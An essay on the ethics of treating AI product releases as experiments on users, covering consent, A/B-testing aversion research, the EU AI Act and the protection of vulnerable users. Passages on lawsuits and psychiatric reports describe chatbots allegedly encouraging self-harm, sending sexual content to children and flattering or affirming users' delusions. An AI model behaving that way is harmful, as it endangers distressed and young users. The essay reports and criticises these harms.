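In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, data governance scholar Linnet Taylor argues that the law has fallen behind and calls generative AI an extreme case of unregulated experimentation. Software companies are used to releasing products in "continual beta", which lets them watch people use unfinished versions. Her other examples of such experimentation include trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps. She also objects that much regulation makes individuals responsible for using AI safely, even though they are the subjects of someone else's experiment.

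In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi imagines a drug company announcing the "gradual iterative deployment" of a drug with known safety problems. He argues that nobody would take this seriously and that technology companies should likewise have to test their products on informed volunteers before releasing them. But regulators approve drugs with known side effects, and a controlled trial would miss some of what happens in ordinary use. His argument supports adding an earlier stage of testing more than it supports waiting until no safety problems remain.

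In the best-known case, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University reported in 2014 that they had altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 Facebook users to see whether other people's emotions affected the users' own. The researchers found that they did, but they hadn't told the users about the experiment or asked for their consent. In *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Mary Gray, an anthropologist at Microsoft Research, argues that many users of AI tools are in much the same position, because researchers study their behaviour without consulting them.

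Koko, an emotional-support non-profit, ran a smaller test on people who were more likely to be in distress. Its service passed anonymous requests for help to volunteer counsellors on the chat platform Discord. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* reports that Koko offered to have GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, draft replies to 30,000 posts. The counsellors accepted about half the time, and could edit or discard the draft. Roughly 4,000 people received advice that the model had at least partly written. They rated these messages higher than purely human ones until they learned how Koko had produced them. Koko then ended the test.

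After Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, described the test publicly in 2023, critics said that it lacked informed consent. He replied that participants had opted in, that they were anonymous, and that a person had checked each reply. Anonymity and human checking concern privacy and safety, not consent. The counsellors had opted in to using the model, but the recipients saw only a note that the reply was "written in collaboration with Kokobot". Kokobot was also the name of the service that delivered every message, so a recipient could easily have taken the note for a routine signature. The change in the ratings suggests that Koko had not told its users something they cared about.

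### The A/B illusion

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist at the American health system Geisinger, thinks much of the outrage over experiments like Facebook's is inconsistent. Facebook had always decided which posts its users saw, but she says in Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that people "freaked out" only when researchers randomised what users would mostly have seen anyway.

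Few people object if a company gives all its customers version A of a product, or gives them all version B, even when nobody knows which is better. But many object if it gives each version to half of them to find out, although no customer receives anything unacceptable. Meyer calls this the "A/B illusion", after A/B tests, the industry's name for such comparisons.

When the education company Pearson added encouraging messages to its software for some students and not for others, critics condemned the test. But students who got no encouragement attempted more problems, so Pearson might have made its software worse for everyone if it had given the messages to all students without a test.

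*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies that tested for the illusion in 5,873 participants. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce deadly infections from catheters. Some read that he would print safety steps on doctors' badges, others that he would put them on posters, and the rest that he would assign patients at random to one method or the other.

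The badges averaged 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but the experiment averaged only 2.74. These are large differences, about 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations. The effect averaged only 0.44 standard deviations in six other areas, including genetic testing and the design of self-driving cars, and almost disappeared in a seventh, basic income. Health professionals reacted to medical experiments about as negatively as the public did.

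The descriptions didn't mention consent. In four of the studies, the researchers sorted participants' written comments. Of the participants who had read about an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who had read about a single policy made the same complaint, even though the people affected had no more say in the policy than in the experiment.

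This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts an untested release and objects only when the developer measures its effects. If a company will change its chatbot anyway, giving the new version to half its users first and comparing the results is better than giving it to everyone and guessing at the effects. But it doesn't show that consent is unnecessary. Meyer and colleagues accept that people can often reasonably demand a say before anyone imposes an untested policy on them. A critic who objects to both the release and the experiment, as Mizrahi does, is consistent.

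### How common the objection is

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), who had reached the opposite conclusion about corporate experiments, disputed the statistics in *Experimentation Aversion*. They give the example of two desserts, one containing dairy and the other peanuts. If 30% of people can't digest dairy and a different 30% are allergic to peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30% of people, but an experiment that assigns the desserts at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if none of those people object to experiments in general.

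A fair test therefore compares the experiment with the policy that each person likes less. Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the rating of the less-liked policy using new answers from 99 people. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the experiment averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policy 3.44, which left no sign of aversion to the experiment. They thought the wording explained the results in the other two scenarios. As worded, a hospital director who runs the experiment knows two ways to save lives and withholds one of them from each patient, while a director who just puts up posters seems to know only one.

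Heck, Chabris and colleagues then asked 1,955 people to rate all three options (*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, 2020). In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked less, so the dessert problem can't explain the whole effect. The exception was self-driving cars, the scenario closest to AI. Across the five scenarios, 44% ranked the experiment as the worst option, but 37% ranked it as the best.

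*Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) reports seven further studies with 5,200 participants. The one that closely copied an original study found the same effect. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, the other six, which varied the wording, countries and recruitment, found no general aversion. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) objected in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the researchers had changed so many things at once that nobody could tell which mattered. The effect seems real in some situations but too sensitive to detail to count as a general attitude.

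For *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public during the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated a trial comparing two options below the option they liked less. They showed little aversion to trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, possibly because nobody could believe that experts already knew what worked. If so, users might accept an AI experiment more readily from a developer that admits what it doesn't know. Vogt and colleagues also mention separate work in which many people objected to trials even when told that researchers would ask for consent, so a lack of consent can't be the only thing that bothers them.

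### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher van de Poel (2015) agrees with the critics that a release is an experiment, but he doesn't think individual consent is the remedy. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Introducing such a technology is a social experiment, even if nobody planned one, because some effects will appear only in use.

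Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new and easy to change, its effects are unknown, and by the time they are clear, people depend on it and changing it is hard. Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and adjusting. OpenAI says much the same about iterative deployment, but van de Poel attaches many more conditions.

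An engineering ethics textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed informed consent as the main condition. Van de Poel objects that nobody could identify everyone a new technology might affect. Even if somebody could, requiring each person's consent would let one refusal block something that benefits millions. The information a sensible person would want may also not exist yet. Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent for everyone else. But requiring unanimity would give each member a veto, and a majority decision would be a vote, not really consent.

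To find a replacement, he sorted the articles of three codes for research on people (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule) under four principles of medical ethics. He then adapted them to technology.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits |
| | 2. Monitoring that respects privacy |
| | 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop |
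| | 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible |
| | 5. Deliberate, gradual scaling up |
| | 6. Flexibility, without locking society into the technology |
| | 7. No weakening of society's resilience |
| Doing good | 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefits |
| | 9. Clear division of responsibilities |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. Informed subjects |
| | 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies |
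| | 12. Subjects' influence over the experiment |
| | 13. Subjects' freedom to withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Exclusion, extra protection or particular benefit for vulnerable subjects |
| | 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits |
| | 16. Reversible harm, or else compensation |

Condition 8 is less demanding than a medical ethics committee would be. Van de Poel doesn't require the benefits to outweigh the risks, because nobody knows enough about an experimental technology to compare them. Condition 11 replaces individual consent with collective approval, and the conditions after it are partly there to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people for everyone else's benefit. He treats each condition as a duty that a stronger moral reason can override, not as an item on a checklist.

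AI developers partly meet some of these conditions. They monitor their hosted systems, can switch them off, and often release them in stages. They do worst on condition 11, since no democratic body approves most releases. The GPT-5.6 preview came closest because an elected government had a say in it, but it arguably still fell short, since the public couldn't see the government's criteria and ordinary users had no influence.

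Van de Poel abandons individual consent too quickly in the case of people who sign up for a service. His objections are strongest for collective risks, such as a nuclear meltdown, which nobody can accept on a neighbour's behalf. A developer knows who its account holders are, and one person can decline a new feature without stopping others from using it. It seems better to ask users to consent to the risks they take themselves, and to rely on collective approval for the risks they impose on others.

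### The conditions in schools

Dekker and colleagues make a similar division in their proposal for testing AI in schools, which van de Poel co-wrote. They keep ordinary informed consent and the right to withdraw, because researchers in a school know who their subjects are. They add public oversight when the software takes over more of the teacher's job, which they measure on a six-level scale adapted from self-driving vehicles. At level 2 the software supports a teacher who stays in control, and at level 6 it controls every task.

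They turn the sixteen conditions into four procedures. The first is gradual testing, which begins with prototypes, moves to a field experiment, and ends with one on a representative sample. They recommend this at the lower levels and would require it from level 4, where teachers begin to hand over supervision.

The second procedure is to look for side effects, such as pupils who come to depend on the software. At level 3, pupils and teachers need an easy way to report problems. From level 4, the teacher sees less, so researchers have to ask about problems themselves, with additional consent. The third procedure is to state in advance why the software should work and what would make the researchers stop.

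The fourth procedure is democratic oversight. An ethics committee and a council of students and staff can handle a study at automation level 2. From level 3, either body can refer a study to a public committee, and at level 6 they must. This is sensible because a simple teaching aid doesn't need a national hearing. But the level of automation is only a rough guide to danger, since a level 2 tool could give a teacher biased advice about which students should repeat a year.

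Nobody has yet tested the procedures in practice. Dekker and colleagues also concede that the procedures don't fully deal with unexpected uses, such as a student using a feedback tool to cheat. The procedures bind only researchers, while a company can sell software to a school without doing any research. Dekker and colleagues want schools to demand good evidence before they buy.

### What an early user could agree to

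If developers asked early users for consent, they would have to explain risks they don't fully understand. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI* that regulators usually know what could go wrong with a drug and where to look for it. For example, they have good methods for measuring liver damage. The possible harms of the most advanced AI models are much harder to list.

Uncertainty about what a new AI system will do makes consent harder but doesn't rule it out. The first people to take a new drug don't know what it will do to them, but they can understand that nobody knows, that most of the risk is to their own bodies, and that someone will monitor them for a set period. Early AI users could get similar information. A user learns far more from the attack success rate that Anthropic published for its browser pilot than from a warning that AI can make mistakes. An honest notice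 would also state that the tests had probably missed some kinds of failure.

Accepting terms of service is weak evidence of informed consent, because many people accept them without reading them. The terms also tend to combine agreement to use the product with agreement to let the company learn from that use, but a developer could ask for these separately. Before a user connects an email or bank account, the developer could also ask a couple of questions to check that the user understands what the agent can do with it.

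Calling a product a "research preview" helps a little because it warns people that the product is unfinished. OpenAI used the label when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, but many early users probably thought they were just trying a new product, a mistake similar to the therapeutic misconception. The label is mostly a disclaimer unless the developer also says what it is trying to find out, how long the preview will last and what would end it.

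People also have to be able to leave. A drug volunteer can withdraw at any time, though the last dose stays in the body for a while. An AI user can close an account, but this doesn't recall emails an agent has already sent or easily remove the influence of old conversations from a trained model. Gray describes a project that handled withdrawal better. ASL Citizen collected about 84,000 videos of American Sign Language with the signers' informed consent and let them withdraw their data at any time. The project had a clear purpose and a known group of contributors, both of which a general chatbot lacks.

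Refusing is also hard if the old version disappears, because someone who dislikes the new default model may have to accept it or give up the service. OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users keep using the old model for three months, but didn't give people on the free plan that option.

Most A/B tests don't need consent in advance. Vogt and colleagues note that ethics boards customarily waive consent for low-risk trials when asking for it would make the study impracticable. A company that compares two menu layouts should likewise be able to proceed without it. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests that researchers can explain a test to participants afterwards when advance notice would spoil the result. The case for asking first is much stronger when a feature can spend a user's money, write to the user's employer or give advice in a crisis.

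### Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act

The European Union already requires consent for one kind of AI test. Article 60 of its AI Act covers companies that test a high-risk system on people in real conditions before putting it on the market. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes certain ones used for hiring, education and credit scoring. The company must submit a plan to a national authority for approval. The test can normally last up to six months and can be extended once for six more, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

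Article 61 requires informed consent before a person takes part. The company has to explain the test's aims, conditions and expected length, the right to refuse or withdraw, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. People who withdraw don't have to give a reason and can have their personal data deleted. The police can run a test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the subjects and their data must be deleted afterwards.

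The two articles come fairly close to van de Poel's conditions on information, withdrawal and reversible harm, but they apply only to listed uses. They don't cover a general chatbot or a personal agent unless the developer intends it for one of those uses. Taylor raises a related problem with regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the EU also supports. She argues that generative AI is already part of so many other applications that it is unclear where a sandbox ends. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026. Later efforts to postpone the Act's main duties for high-risk systems concerned a different chapter.

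The consent requirement also ends when the test does. A job applicant can refuse to take part in the trial of a hiring tool but may have no choice about the finished version. This looks like the inconsistency that Meyer complains about. The reason for the difference is that a high-risk system on the market is supposed to have met the Act's safety requirements, while a system under test may not have. But if those requirements miss the faults that appear in wide use, the first people to encounter the finished tool are still taking part in an experiment, and one that doesn't require their consent.

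### Evidence that would help

The two sides disagree about whether a large benefit to society justifies exposing people to a risk they haven't accepted, which is a moral question that a survey can't answer. They also disagree about facts that researchers could check.

One open question is whether early users know they are part of a test. Researchers could ask them what they think the developer is trying to learn. A developer could also show some new customers its usual terms and others a single page on known failures and unanswered questions. If nearly everyone in both groups joined and connected the same kinds of accounts, the lack of proper consent would look less serious. If many of those who saw the page did not join, the developer would have been relying on its customers' ignorance.

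Heck's method would help separate the objections. Participants could compare releasing a new agent to everyone at once with releasing it to a random half of users first, each with and without users' consent. People who object only to the random release may be under the A/B illusion. Developers should take the objection more seriously when people dislike both releases unless the company asks first, because that complaint is consistent.

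The most useful figures would be the rates of harm among a system's first users and among people who joined a year later. If the rates were similar, early users would have taken little extra risk and the comparison with a first-in-human trial would be weaker. Developers hold most of the records needed to calculate these rates, and a company that thinks its releases are too safe to require consent could publish those records.

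## Whether vulnerable people should be excluded, protected or included

Consent works best when people can weigh a risk and say no. A ten-year-old can't do that reliably, and someone in a manic episode may agree to almost anything. Researchers have therefore often kept such people out of early trials, but many ethicists now think that excluding them also does harm. AI developers face the same choice with less information, because they often don't know who is using their product.

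### Three accounts of vulnerability

Van Kempen and colleagues take three accounts of vulnerability from the philosophical literature. On the inherent account, everyone is vulnerable because anyone can go hungry, lose sleep or become isolated. On the categorical account, whole groups are vulnerable because of a shared feature. Children, for example, are still developing the capacity to make their own decisions. On the contextual account, vulnerability depends on circumstances, so a healthy man with a low income may be in no danger of exploitation until someone offers him money to test a drug.

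The inherent account can't help anyone choose subjects, though it does support some basic protection for all of them. The categorical account makes exclusion easy, since a clinic can check a date of birth. On the contextual account the same person may be vulnerable in one trial and not in another, so it often makes more sense to change the circumstances than to turn the person away. Van Kempen and colleagues mostly favor this approach, although they accept that the categorical one may be right for children. (One change they suggest is not paying volunteers, which has its own costs for people who need the money.)

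The 2024 version of the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, the best-known international code for medical research, combines the last two accounts. It attributes vulnerability to factors that may be "fixed or contextual and dynamic". It also warns that when vulnerable groups have distinctive health needs, excluding them from research can worsen their disadvantages. Researchers must therefore weigh the harms of exclusion against the harms of inclusion. PREPARED, a European research-ethics project, called the declaration's focus on "some" people misleading, because everyone in a vulnerable situation should get the protections. That criticism seems fair if vulnerability depends on the situation.

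In the Leiden review, the most common reason for excluding vulnerable people is doubt about their capacity to give informed consent, which 17 publications mention. The doubt is mostly about children, people with cognitive impairments, and people who have only recently received a diagnosis or become disabled. Five publications cite the risk of exploitation, four of them in relation to people who are poor or live in poor countries. In favor of inclusion, eight publications mention that it would let a group benefit more from later treatments.

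Five of the eight are also among the 17, so these aren't really two opposing camps. Doubt about a group's consent doesn't mean that the group would come to more physical harm, and only three publications argue that children or pregnant women would face a higher relative risk. Researchers can also partly address doubts about consent without excluding people, for example by asking a child's parents, or by asking a person with bipolar disorder during a stable period.

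### Children and pregnant women

A child's developing organs may handle a drug differently from an adult's, so if researchers have tested the drug only in adults, a doctor treating a child has to estimate the dose. Pregnancy also changes how the body handles drugs, but a woman with epilepsy can't safely stop her medicine for nine months, even if nobody has studied it in pregnancy. She and her doctor are then experimenting without a protocol, and usually nobody collects the result. Excluding pregnant women from trials protects them from the risks of the trial, but it may move the risk into ordinary treatment, where other people learn less from it.

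This argument is stronger against excluding a group from all research than against excluding it from the first trial. A first dose is usually too low to help a child, and adult results can rule out the worst drugs before any child takes one. Children are harmed when the later study never happens. There are exceptions, such as transplanting lab-grown liver tissue into children. One publication in the review argues that researchers may be unable to get the necessary data for this from anyone else. For most drugs, though, it seems reasonable to leave children out at first, as long as somebody has planned when and how to study them.

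### What the figures on chatbots show

The largest published figures on AI users in distress come from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly users who showed signs of three kinds of trouble. The last column below applies those shares to a billion people, because OpenAI says ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users by September 2026.

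| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, and the shares may have changed since October 2025. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the results considerably. Even if the true figures were half as large, ChatGPT would still reach many people whom no phase I clinic would accept as healthy volunteers.

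The estimates can't show that ChatGPT made anybody ill. Any population of a billion includes many people who are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them will write about it to a chatbot. Distressed people may also use chatbots more than others. Even emotional attachment to the chatbot could partly reflect loneliness that users already felt.

A 2026 survey cited in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot, and 40% mentioned ChatGPT. These figures include homework help, so they don't measure how many children treat a chatbot as a companion or how many come to harm. But they do show that it's too late to keep most children away from chatbots until researchers have finished studying adults.

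The lawsuits against Character.AI, whose users chat with bots often modelled on celebrities or fictional characters, provide another kind of evidence. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, alleging that its platform was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families later sued, claiming that its bots had sent their children sexual content or encouraged self-harm or violence. The company agreed in 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, and filed for bankruptcy in October, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

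A lawsuit can show in detail how a chatbot might have contributed to a death, because the family may have records of the conversations. But companies settle for many reasons, so a settlement doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the death. Lawsuits also don't show how often chatbots cause harm or help people, because families sue after the worst outcomes and not when, for example, a chatbot persuades a child to talk to a parent.

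The evidence shows that vulnerable people use these products in large numbers and that serious harm is plausible, but not how much of their distress the products cause. Anyone choosing among the three main policies has to do so without knowing this.

### Keeping people out

The first policy is to exclude vulnerable people. After the lawsuits began, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its bots, though they could still create one-time stories and videos. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill to bar companies from offering "companion" chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation (Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026)).

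Others want to exclude some adults as well. In Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a co-author call for tools to screen out the people most susceptible to a chatbot's flattery. Their list includes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, grandiosity, violent thoughts, social isolation or a belief in conspiracy theories. They base this on a search of academic databases and news reports, which found many alarming cases but can't show how common they are. The list is also very broad. Anyone can become socially isolated, and isolated people might be among those with most to gain from a chatbot that worked well.

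The think-tank analyst Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that age verification and blanket bans repeat measures that failed on social media, and that they cut children off from useful tools. He prefers parental controls, transparency, and safeguards aimed at documented harms. His point about useful tools applies less to a ban on companion bots than to a ban on all chatbots. It is reasonable to treat the two products differently, because a child can do without a simulated romantic partner more easily than without help in chemistry.

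Even a well-chosen ban needs a way to tell who is a child. Since January 2026 OpenAI has tried to infer this for ChatGPT users from account details and behaviour. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day when it is active. Its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. If the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage restrictions, and an adult can remove them by sending a selfie to an outside verification company.

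The system mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. It mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Sherwood News. OpenAI was then planning an "adult mode", which its council of mental health experts unanimously opposed. The company later delayed it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck in the teenage version and objected, on privacy grounds, to proving their age.

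A developer that restricts people when in doubt will miss fewer users who need protection but restrict more who don't. OpenAI prefers this approach, which is sensible while the restrictions are mild, because an adult who can't get gory role-play for a day loses little. Locking people out entirely on the same guess would be harder to justify.

### Why a clinic can screen better

A phase I clinic examines volunteers before it admits them, so it has a fair chance of catching those who hide an illness to get paid. A chatbot developer mostly has an email address, a stated age and whatever the person types. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, point out that it isn't known how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age.

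Screening is even harder when a condition is rare. Suppose a test for psychosis or mania catches 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest, which would be very good for a test that relies on chat messages. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, 700 of a million users would have signs of the condition, and the test would find 630 of them. It would also flag almost 10,000 people without them, so only about one in 17 flagged users would be a true case. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, saying that its system has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the conversations that matter.

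A flag with that error rate is good enough for making the chatbot more careful or showing the number of a crisis line, since 16 people see something they didn't need and one may get help. Using it to close accounts would needlessly take the service away from 16 people, and the seventeenth might lose the only thing they were confiding in.

People would also learn to hide their distress. A user who knows that mentioning suicide will end the conversation has a reason not to mention it. The developer would then see fewer signs of distress, even though users were just as distressed as before.

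Screening at the start also misses people who become vulnerable later. Frances and his co-author describe a man whom a chatbot convinced that he was living in a simulated reality. He had no history of mental illness, so no entry test would have excluded him. A phase I volunteer takes a drug for days or weeks under observation, but someone may use a chatbot through a divorce, a bereavement or a year of bad sleep. The contextual account of vulnerability fits these changes much better than a list of excluded groups, and it supports monitoring how people fare during use.

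### Separate safeguards

The second policy is to give vulnerable people access and protect them. After the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide, the company promised to "prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025)). It introduced parental controls that September and, on 18 August 2026, a set of features called ChatGPT for Teens. These reduce sensitive content, limit how far the chatbot can present itself as a friend, and can alert a linked parent to signs of danger.

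The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested the product with more than 4,000 prompts, running the same ones before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but after the launch it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made. Testers also raised suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

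OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported. That might explain the missing alerts. It doesn't obviously explain the missed referrals, which happen in the chat itself. (Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, which if anything makes the harsh verdict more credible.)

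The institute also found that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI's system relies partly on habits that build up over time, so it may do better with real teenagers than with accounts a few days or weeks old. Still, it should give more weight to a user saying how old they are than to the time of day they log in.

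Parents can't easily correct such a mistake. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* tells parents that if the system wrongly moves a teenager to an adult account, only the teenager can verify his or her age. A 16-year-old who prefers the adult version has little reason to do so. Parental controls also protect only the children whose parents use them. Torney and Radesky say that most families didn't benefit from these controls on social media, because people didn't understand them or didn't adopt them. A package of bills that a US Senate committee approved in August 2026 would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" (Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*), but parents would still have to choose to open them.

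Safeguards that apply to everybody avoid much of this. If a chatbot is built not to confirm anyone's belief that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, nobody has to work out which users are ill. OpenAI estimates that an autumn 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80% across conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance. That is encouraging, but OpenAI set the standards and assessed the replies itself, and the estimate doesn't measure how the replies affected users.

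### Studies that include vulnerable people

The third policy is to include vulnerable people deliberately, in studies with clinicians and proper consent. OpenAI has done part of this. For the update, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors wrote ideal answers, rated replies or advised the company. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. But they agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. Since experts disagree that often about the same text, it would help to know how patients respond to it.

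A study could recruit people with bipolar disorder while they were stable and ask them then to consent to taking part and to a clinician stepping in if they became manic. Half would use a chatbot with new safeguards, and the other half would use the version already on sale. A clinician would see everyone weekly, and researchers would watch for dangerous conversations, as was done in the Therabot trial. The protocol would state in advance what would stop the study.

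A chatbot study that gave people with bipolar disorder a weekly appointment would be easier to justify than a first drug trial in the same people. Nobody can take an unreleased drug at home, so a drug trial creates all of the risk. Many people with bipolar disorder presumably use chatbots already, and the weekly appointment would probably make them safer. This argument doesn't apply to a new kind of product that the public can't yet get. For such a product, it seems better to start with adults who are well.

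Consent is harder to handle with teenagers. Researchers would normally ask a parent as well as the teenager, but some teenagers confide in a chatbot because they can't talk to their parents, and many of them wouldn't join a study that required a parent's signature. An ethics committee could perhaps let an independent clinician take the parent's place for older teenagers in low-risk studies.

Supervised studies may also underestimate harm, because the weekly appointment may prevent some of it. Good results therefore wouldn't prove that the chatbot is safe for someone who uses it without supervision. The studies would also be too small to catch rare harms. But they could show which safeguards work better and whether a group benefits from the chatbot, and developers currently know little about either.

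On present evidence, different groups seem to need different policies. Excluding children from companion bots is defensible because the alleged harms are grave and the benefits unproven, but only if someone studies those harms and benefits in the meantime. For general chatbots, strong safeguards for everyone, with extra ones for accounts that seem to belong to children, are probably better than excluding people. Excluding adults because of their mental health looks like the worst option, since the screening would be wrong most of the time and would lead people to hide their symptoms.

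### A gradual rollout and a state ban

Better evidence could change these judgements, and some of it wouldn't require a new experiment. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens gradually, so for a while some teenagers had the new safeguards and others didn't. If the order was roughly random, comparing the two groups would give a fair estimate of what the safeguards did. The comparison would need outcomes measured outside ChatGPT, such as surveys of mood and sleep or visits to emergency departments, because the chat records of a teenager who has stopped confiding in the chatbot may look like those of one who has recovered.

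If New York's ban takes effect, researchers could compare teenagers there with those in similar states without one. If self-harm fell only in New York, that would support exclusion. If companion use hardly fell because teenagers had lied about their age or moved to less careful products, the ban would have left them less protected, with little benefit.

For psychosis, it would be most useful to know whether heavy chatbot use began before or after the first symptoms. Researchers could ask people admitted with a first episode for permission to read their chat histories, and compare them with those of similar people who stayed well. Heavy use that began only after the first symptoms would suggest that illness leads people to use chatbots heavily. If heavy use usually came earlier, and the chatbot had agreed with each new delusion as it formed, the case for safeguards that cover every user would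 be much stronger, because most of those people would have passed any screening test on the day they signed up.

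## How doses are raised, and how three trials went wrong

Even investigators who choose their first subjects carefully can hurt them by giving too much of a drug, giving it to several people at once, or continuing for too long. Investigators follow rules for raising doses that are meant to prevent this, and some of those rules came from trials that went badly.

### Choosing the first dose

Researchers choose a first dose in two main ways. The more traditional one starts from the highest dose that did animals no harm, the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL). Researchers work out the dose that would give a person the same exposure to the drug, then divide it by a safety factor.

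The other method starts from the lowest dose that is expected to have any effect on people, the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL). Researchers estimate this partly by testing the drug on human cells to see how tightly it binds to its target and how much of the target a given dose would occupy.

The two methods can give very different starting doses. If monkeys tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight only because the drug barely acts on them, a five-hundredth of that dose could still have a powerful effect on a human. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) cites a warning that this problem affects most monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that each bind to a particular target. MABEL is safer in such cases, though it depends on researchers testing the right human cells.

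The European Medicines Agency lets the company choose between these methods based on how much it knows about the drug. But healthy volunteers should start below the dose researchers expect to be active, unless there is a strong scientific reason to start higher. The agency accepts that such a low dose may be wrong for some patients, since someone with a few months to live could spend several weeks on a dose that can't work.

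### From one dose to the next

A typical group might have eight people, six on the drug and two on placebo. With sentinel dosing, one of the six takes the drug first, perhaps alongside someone on placebo, while the rest wait.

This protects the others from reactions that are both fast and common. One subject is enough to reveal a drug that harms everyone within hours. But if the drug harms one person in ten, the sentinel will be fine 90% of the time, and the rest of the group will then receive it before anyone has seen the harm.

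The guideline sets no standard number of hours to wait, because the right wait depends on how long the drug and its effects last and on how much is still unknown. A protocol can allow investigators to lengthen the review between groups if something worries them, but they need a formal amendment to shorten it. Dose increases should be smaller when harm rises steeply with the dose, or when doctors might not notice damage until it is irreversible.

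Group sizes often have a weaker justification. The Royal Statistical Society complained that researchers choose them by custom. It recommended that they first define what would count as safe, since they can't calculate how many subjects a safety test needs without that definition.

Besides the stopping rules based on reactions, the European Medicines Agency generally expects a limit on the amount of drug in the blood. Investigators should apply this limit to the person with the highest level, because a group average can hide somebody whose body clears the drug slowly.

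### The 3+3 rule in numbers

Cancer researchers have traditionally used a simpler rule, called "3+3". Investigators give a dose to three patients. If none has a serious reaction, they move to the next dose. If one does, they give the same dose to three more patients and move up only if none of those three has a serious reaction. In every other case they stop raising the dose.

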